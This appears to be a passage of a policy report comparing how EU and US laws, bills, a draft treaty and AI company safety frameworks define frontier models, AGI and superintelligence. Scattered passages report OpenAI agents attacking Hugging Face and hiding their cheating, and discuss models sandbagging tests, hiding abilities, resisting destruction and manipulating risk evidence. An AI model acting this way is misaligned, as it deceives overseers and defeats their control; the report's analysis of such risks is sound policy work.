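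California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's database (*California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers or actions. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

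Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers that meet only the compute test must publish a less detailed report about each model. They must also report critical safety incidents. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have only these lighter duties. A company with $5 billion in revenue whose largest model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train would have no duties under this law.

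The original bill for New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. As chips became cheaper, some training runs above 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the law. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model, however little compute the distillation took.

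New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It drops the cost test and the clause on distillation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

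| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Dangerous model below the threshold | The Commission can designate it | Outside the definition |
| Harmless model above the threshold | The developer can argue for an exception | Inside the definition |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The state legislature |

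The American laws leave less to argue about than the European one, but they are less flexible. A developer first decides for itself whether it meets the definition, and a state could challenge that decision in court. Neither side could rely on evidence about what the model can do, because the definition depends only on compute and the breadth of the model's training and uses.

In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute over a judgement about general intelligence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt the changes.

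New York puts a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of its law. The office can issue rules to implement the law and will recommend updates every year from 2028, but it probably cannot change the 10^26 figure by rule, because that figure is in the statute itself. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

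### How well compute tracks capability

Erben and colleagues found that a model's capability had become less closely linked to the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They cited reinforcement learning, training data generated by other models, and models that do more computation while answering. They said the field was changing so fast that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

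DeepSeek made R1 in January 2025 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. R1 matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. Yet training DeepSeek-V3 had used only about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold, and the reinforcement learning added comparatively little. The EU's rules for such models did not apply until August 2025, so the Commission did not have to decide whether R1 was one of the most advanced models.

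A more capable model can take less compute to train than a weaker one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable OpenAI model, apparently because OpenAI had concentrated on improving a smaller model after pre-training. Epoch AI had to estimate because OpenAI does not publish its compute figures. If the estimate is right, a regulator who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

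Both the EU and the American states count compute used for reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, so a developer can't stay below them by moving compute from pre-training to this later stage. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model much more or much less than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability.

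None of the three laws counts the compute used when a finished model answers customers' questions. A system may solve a harder problem by working for an hour instead of a minute, with no change to its training total. Extra software can also improve a model's results without more training, as Nvidia's additions to Claude Opus 5 did on ARC-AGI-3.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. If a developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then distilled it into a small one using 5 × 10^24, the small model could have many of the large one's abilities while staying below every threshold. The developer would still have duties if the law covered the large model, but a different company that trained its model on a competitor's outputs might have no duties.

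A modification can also make a model more dangerous without making it much more capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of that compute.

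Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed compute threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, two years after a model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, a developer could match its performance with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. A harmful ability that first appeared above the threshold could then appear well below it.

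This matters less under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, because a model that only matches a two-year-old one is no longer among the most advanced. But some dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, do not depend on how it ranks against other models. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

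### Too many models above the line

Bigger budgets cause the opposite problem, because developers keep training models of ordinary ability that exceed a fixed threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) stated that "a handful of companies" were then developing models with systemic risk. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that "tens of models" would probably cross that threshold in the coming months.

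Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the American threshold of 10^26. Erben and colleagues think regulators should use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even GovAI's low estimate of 45 is more than twice that many, though it counts all models released by then, including obsolete ones.

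Bertuzzi wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. An internal Commission note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) did list a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year, and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The official text of the Act still had the 10^25 figure as of 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could begin fining developers under these rules.

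No developer is publicly known to have asked the Commission for an exception, or to have kept a model just below a threshold to avoid the law. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments that developers submit, so a developer could have contested its status without the public knowing. A low compute total alone would not prove avoidance, because DeepSeek and OpenAI both had strong commercial reasons to get better results from less compute.

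### A filter or a measure of danger

Defenders of compute thresholds propose them as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, so they do not need to show that every model above the threshold is dangerous. Erben and colleagues argue that other measures perform worse when regulators need an answer before a model is in use. On this view, it is worse for a regulator to learn about a dangerous model too late, when the harm may be impossible to undo, than for a developer to spend some time and money notifying the Commission about a mediocre one.

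Compute is also harder to manipulate than test results. A company that wants to avoid regulation could train its model to do badly on the official benchmarks while keeping its real abilities. To reduce its training compute, it would have to change how it built the model, which might make the model worse. This advantage shrinks as developers find ways to build strong models with less compute, but it remains as long as leading companies buy very large numbers of chips.

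The argument that compute serves as an initial filter fits the EU's law better than the American ones. In the EU, the Commission can examine a model's abilities once the model crosses the compute threshold, and it can also examine models below the threshold. California and New York assign duties by compute and revenue alone, with no second test of the model. Those duties are largely disclosure, so they are less of a burden if they fall on the wrong company.

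Critics want a test that tracks danger more directly than training compute does. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support fixed thresholds. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a capability threshold instead. A regulator would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks, using weights calculated from how existing models' results vary together, and compare the total with that of a chosen reference model.

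The proposed benchmark test would cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-R1. But its benchmarks include HumanEval, a programming test, and the hardest questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Leading models now score close to the maximum on both, so these benchmarks can no longer separate the best models from the next best. The regulator would have to keep replacing benchmarks and recalculating the weights, and a developer could dispute each change. Before a model was trained, the regulator could also apply the test only to a forecast of its scores.

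Another study for the Joint Research Centre, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes measuring systemic risk by how many people use a model. This measure could identify a widely used model whose small errors affect millions of people. It would miss a powerful model that a company used only internally, or that only a few criminals had downloaded.

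The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that regulation should focus on the developer rather than individual models. For example, a law could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, and accountants could check that spending. A covered company's duties would extend to everything it built, including distilled and internal models, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model became a new one.

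California and New York rely partly on a company's revenue to decide which duties apply. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build, because a well-funded one might train a frontier model before it has anything to sell. It would have only the lighter duties until its revenue for a calendar year passed $500 million. A test based on research spending would cover this company earlier, though it would still miss a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply.

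Legislators could also set a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. GovAI's researchers calculated that a threshold at one-tenth of that run's compute would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to what Erben and colleagues recommend. If the largest run had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and the 400-billion-parameter model would fall below it. However, developers keep their largest runs secret, so a regulator would have to collect the compute figures and announce the threshold in advance. Otherwise, a company could begin training without knowing whether the law applied to it.

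## Bills and statutes that define AGI or superintelligence

Compute thresholds let legislators regulate advanced AI without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. Since 2025, however, some American lawmakers have put one or both terms into a defence statute and several bills, and President Trump has put "Super Intelligence" into an executive order. Depending on the text, a system that met the definition could have no legal effect or could lead to prison sentences of 20 years for its developers.

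### Terms that change nobody's duties

Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026, and the White House announced it the same day in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on their websites and in other non-statutory documents. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines the new term as everything that federal law already calls AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, such as a spam filter. The definition is easy to apply, but it is too broad to serve as a trigger for provisions meant only for the most powerful systems.

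Dickey concludes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The 60 days ended on 28 November, and Giella's article of 6 December mentions no new definition. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use the new term only for models near or above the "high bar of super intelligence".

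Congress had already put AGI into law, in the annual act that authorises US military spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe this as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, which helps provisions that might never pass on their own. Section 1535 of the act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), became law on 18 December 2025. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

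The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and study how people could override AI in military operations. If the Pentagon has kept to the timetable, the committee has existed since the spring and has met at least twice. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

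Section 1535 does not define AGI, although an earlier bill by Senator Mike Rounds, *S. 2604* (2025), defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". That bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same deadlines and nearly the same members as the committee in section 1535. The enacted version renamed the committee but kept the bill's definition of "innovation ecosystem", a phrase for regional networks of companies, universities and government bodies, so the drafters probably noticed that the AGI definition was gone. They may have disagreed about it or thought it unnecessary because no right or duty depended on it.

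A committee can study AGI without a legal definition, but if its report predicts AGI by 2029, nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction came true unless the committee supplies its own definition. The committee closes on 31 December 2027, which could be about when AGI arrives if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

### A testing duty that starts with compute

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

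- It can work effectively by itself for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
- It can match or exceed people's cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It might be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly defeat human control.

An AI must have all three characteristics, which makes the definition fairly narrow, but the last one is very loose. The AI need only "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly" get around human oversight. A coding agent with access to its own training software might meet this part of the definition.

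This looseness would matter little in practice, because developers' duties depend on whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train, not on the definition. Developers of such models would have to take part in a new testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Those that refused could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would have none of these duties even if the model had all three characteristics of superintelligence.

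The department would use the definition to advise Congress on whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, it would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization". An official who misjudged how close a system was to superintelligence would mislead Congress, but no one would be fined or freed from an obligation as a direct result.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about regulation, called the programme a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. The objection has some force because a company that must hand over its model weights before a release is already regulated in any ordinary sense. But the bill would require developers to undergo tests without requiring them to pass, so a company that cooperated could still release a model that did alarmingly badly. Stricter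 rules would need another act of Congress, as would any change to the 10^26 threshold.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a wider AI package that includes an Energy Department programme of the same name. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

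### The Sanders–Casar ban

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. They cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a UK bill had the same aim.

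In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

In the summary, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The comparison with people closely resembles the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but Hawley and Blumenthal also required autonomy and a capacity for self-modification, while Sanders and Casar treat the comparison as sufficient. A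 system that only equals people at a broad range of tasks does not meet even the usual idea of AGI, so a ban on superintelligence with this wording would also cover AGI.

The sponsors published the full text on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the text's definition as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This wording may reflect a real change or only a loose paraphrase. If the sponsors did change the definition, the change was large. Suppose a system is better than people in four of ten domains, equal to them in two and worse in four. It matches or exceeds them in six domains, which is surely a broad range, but it beats them in only four, which is not most.

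The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. According to Stan, the pause would begin immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. At first, the pause would affect far more companies than the ban, since dozens of models had already crossed the EU's identical threshold.

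Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Neither chamber is known to have voted on it.

Sanders had tried a simpler approach in March 2026 with a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). An inspector can see whether a company is building a data centre, but people could find it harder to agree on whether a later law protected the public well enough to end the moratorium.

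### Applying the ban to GPT-6 Astra

The table applies the sponsors' definition to GPT-6 Astra, with the test results reported at its launch in September.

| Element | Evidence about Astra | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the abilities, or could easily be modified to have them | Different software raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%; without safeguards it scored 100% on ExploitBench | Judge the model in its strongest form |
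| Matches or exceeds people | It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but OpenAI gave no human scores for its tests of office work | Yes at some tasks, unproven at others |
| Cognitive performance | Astra works through a computer | Its inability to do manual work is irrelevant |
| A broad range of domains or tasks | Very strong in mathematics and cybersecurity; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Arguably yes |
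| Most domains or tasks (Stan's account) | No published comparison with people covers most cognitive tasks | Not shown |
| Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | No public test shows this | Not shown |

A prosecutor could make a reasonable case against OpenAI under the wording in the summary, but would probably lose under the wording Stan describes. The definition is easier to meet than the one in the 2019 Microsoft contract because it excludes manual work and requires a system only to match people, not outperform them. It also prevents a developer from relying on safeguards that somebody could easily remove, though it doesn't define "easily". Retraining that costs $1,000 is presumably easy, but a $10 million project might be easy for a large company and impossible for anyone else.

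The new department would make the first assessment, since it would monitor leading systems throughout their development. If it sought a prison sentence, however, it would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. A judge in a contract dispute can choose the better of two plausible readings, but in a criminal case American courts may resolve serious ambiguity in favour of the accused. If an expert witness showed that "a broad range" had two sensible meanings, that might be enough for an acquittal.

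The best evidence would be the developer's internal tests and its executives' public statements. Brockman's remark that "we're there" on AGI would have helped OpenAI under the old Microsoft contract, but under this bill a prosecutor could read it to the jury. Developers would therefore have strong reason to deny that their systems were as capable as people, and perhaps to avoid running tests that could show it.

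The disempowerment test would be even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity. The department would have to test skills such as hacking, persuasion and evading supervision separately, then ask experts whether a system could combine them on a large enough scale. Axios reported that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their instructions. This is good evidence that the agents could deceive people, but far from enough to show that they could take control from humanity.

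The bill would ban development as well as release, but a developer cannot be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. A company might expect an ordinary improvement and get a system that meets the definition. Prosecutors normally have to prove knowledge or intent, so the company could plausibly argue in its defence that it did not expect the system to be so capable.

The sponsors partly addressed this with what they call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems that display these characteristics, which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. If so, this part of the bill could matter more than the ban on superintelligence, because the agents in the July incident had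 already shown deception. Stan, however, describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, which would make the rule much milder.

### A draft treaty that counts chips

A national ban would not stop a company in another country. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement, but does not specify its terms.

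The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, had published a detailed draft in November 2025. It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely. The draft describes superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction, which is similar to the disempowerment test in the Sanders–Casar bill. But a government could act against a developer without first showing that its system fits this description. The main limit is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

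MIRI's team relied on compute because the countries in the agreement would not trust one another. If China accused an American company of building superintelligence, the company could reply that its model was far less capable, and China could not check without access to the model. Inspectors can, however, count chips and monitor how their owners use them. As in the EU, a compute limit would also apply before a dangerous system existed.

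The draft would therefore put any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. At half their peak speed, 16 of these chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small group that stayed below the monitoring threshold could break the training limit only very slowly. Going faster would require more chips, which inspectors might notice.

MIRI's 10^24 limit is a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would be exempt from that pause but is more than three times MIRI's limit. MIRI chose a low number to leave a margin for error, so the limit would also forbid new models that nobody would call superintelligent. Its team acknowledged that better training methods could still undermine the agreement, and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

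The team also could not avoid definitions altogether. The draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, to stop better algorithms from eroding the compute limit, and someone would have to decide which research that covers. For example, a paper on making training cheaper might help a hospital build a diagnostic tool and also bring superintelligence closer, and counting chips would not settle whether the research broke the rules.

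### Naming the danger in law

The best argument for defining superintelligence in law is that the definition covers the danger directly, at least if someone can measure a system's abilities. Officials could enforce a ban on superintelligence even if a developer found a way to build it with 10^23 operations, too few for a law based only on compute to apply. The definition also helps voters and judges understand what the law is for.

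Vagueness is a more serious objection to a criminal ban than to a contract. The US Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a law so unclear that they cannot tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or decide how much was too much. A developer accused of building an AI system that matches people in "a broad range of domains" could make a similar argument.

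Supporters of a ban could reply that other laws combine a broad prohibition with precise lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals for any purpose it does not permit, including chemicals nobody has yet invented. It also lists chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Similarly, a law could ban superintelligence in general terms, and a regulator could publish the tests and scores it would treat as evidence. Developers would then know in advance when they risked breaking the law. The analogy is weaker on evidence, because a chemist can identify a nerve agent from a sample, while experts can disagree about whether a model is superintelligent even after seeing every test result.

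Developers could also try to evade a definition based on abilities by training a model to do badly on the official tests, or by dividing its abilities among several systems, none of which met the definition alone. The words "can easily be modified" would help against the first tactic, because a developer that could quickly restore the hidden abilities would still be breaking the law. They would help less against the second unless a court treated the separate systems as one.

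The sponsors' wording is most vulnerable to the objection that the bill overreaches. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But a system able to make those breakthroughs might well match people across a broad range of scientific tasks. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

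The sponsors could respond by raising the threshold, for example by banning only systems that exceed the best experts in nearly every field. That definition would exclude today's models and be much closer to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence. But a system that met it might already be able to hide its abilities from the officials testing it or resist the order to destroy it. Legislators who fear that outcome have a reason to set a lower threshold and accept that it will cover some useful systems, although they could then say openly that they are banning AGI.

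## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks that laws now reach

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define a system's intelligence as a whole. AI developers use narrower tests in their safety frameworks, the published documents in which they specify the safeguards that different capabilities require. They choose abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set a capability threshold for each. A model can cross one threshold without crossing the others, so nobody has to decide whether it is generally intelligent.

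Company safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws have turned some of the promises into legal duties for the largest developers.

### Thresholds for automating AI research

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it would significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth covers automated research.

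The research threshold is closest of the four to an AGI trigger, because AI research is difficult and varied intellectual work. For now, Anthropic tests for this threshold only in AI research. The company reasons that AI able to speed up its own development could quickly bring about all the other dangers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. The table compares Anthropic's with the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and with the levels in DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

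| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
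| Google DeepMind | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates |

Each developer considers a threshold met if a model satisfies either column. The developers have answered some of the questions that the Microsoft contract left open. The contract's phrase "outperforms humans" did not specify which humans, whereas Anthropic and DeepMind compare a model with their own staff and state how much the model may cost. OpenAI uses 2024 as a fixed baseline, so the standard does not rise as its researchers get faster with AI's help.

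The thresholds still differ a good deal. A model that could replace one DeepMind team might be far from replacing Anthropic's whole research staff. A threshold that uses the word "substantially" also requires more judgement to apply than one that uses "double" or "a fifth".

Even doubling is harder to apply than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and get three times as much from each operation, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one. The company must compare the new rate with what it would have expected without AI's help, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. It must then judge whether automation is a plausible cause, as opposed to more staff or chips.

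Anthropic makes this judgement itself. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Once a model crosses the research threshold, the plan includes a review by at least one disinterested expert.

### What the laws require

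California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, and to explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

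New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of these states sets the threshold for automated AI research. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a company for breaking its commitments but not for making undemanding ones, so a very high threshold is easier to comply with than a low one. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by AI without meaningful human oversight, and AI that escapes its developer's control. It does not list the automation of research, so a developer might reasonably leave that threshold out.

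Anthropic's research threshold may not bind the company under SB 53. Anthropic says in its policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks" where they differ from the policy. If its SB 53 compliance framework did not contain the threshold, Anthropic could misapply the threshold without breaking the law's requirement to follow its published framework.

The EU gives developers less freedom. Those that sign its July 2025 code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable capability tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They send their framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and must normally let independent evaluators test the model. The Commission can therefore question whether a tier is appropriate, although the company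 still drafts it.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, under unfair-competition and nuisance law, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

### How Anthropic decided

Anthropic has had to apply its research thresholds repeatedly and published its conclusions in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Until February 2026, the first of the two thresholds was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic's evaluators gave models research tasks and compared the results with what a person could achieve in a set time.

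The models soon became too capable for the tests. In one task, the model had to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The evaluators thought a fourfold speed-up would take an expert four to eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speed-up in February 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, so they could no longer help show that it was below the threshold.

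But this did not mean Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. The tasks had clear goals and quick feedback, whereas a researcher has to choose what to work on and notice when a result looks wrong. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

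The survey covered the right subject, and its respondents knew both the job and the model. But the sample was only 16 people, who worked for a company that would face extra duties if they said yes. The spread of their productivity estimates also suggests that they were not measuring the same thing. A reader of a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later suggested that outsiders write the questions for AI companies' surveys of their researchers.

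Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

Two weeks later the company replaced the entry-level test. Its next major decision concerned the pace of progress, which Anthropic measures with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, and puts them all on one scale. A model can get a score without taking every test. When models saturate the existing benchmarks, evaluators can add harder ones without starting a new scale.

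Anthropic's leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on this index. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend, or roughly five months of extra progress. Whether that counts as doubling the rate of progress depends on the period measured. Over three months, the trend would add 3.4 points and the jump would raise the total gain to 9.2, which is 2.7 times the normal rate. Over a year, the jump would raise the total gain from 13.6 points to 19.4, which is only 1.4 times the normal rate.

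Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research and reported that staff who used the model every day did not think it was close to replacing them. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored within a point or so of the old trend, which is only weak evidence against a lasting acceleration because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview.

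In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This is far from replacing the whole research staff. The estimate also doesn't show that research had doubled in speed. If the 26% had taken no time and people had done the rest at the same pace as before, the same research would have taken 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times.

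The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because experiments have to wait for chips. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The company's policy warns that, at this threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. Nothing suggests that such manipulation happened in August, but an independent estimate by people would be more persuasive.

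### Safeguards without a clear yes

Developers can avoid some of these judgements by adding safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic first did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it activated stronger protections because it could no longer rule this out. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

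Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its actual capability thresholds. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but after more tests the company concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold. An alert gives staff time to prepare, and they can act on it without first determining whether the model has reached the capability threshold.

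Anthropic extended the precautionary approach to AI research with Claude Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required a written case for any model that crossed the entry-level threshold, identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model was below the threshold. The decision about the threshold then mattered less, because Anthropic had already done much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed it.

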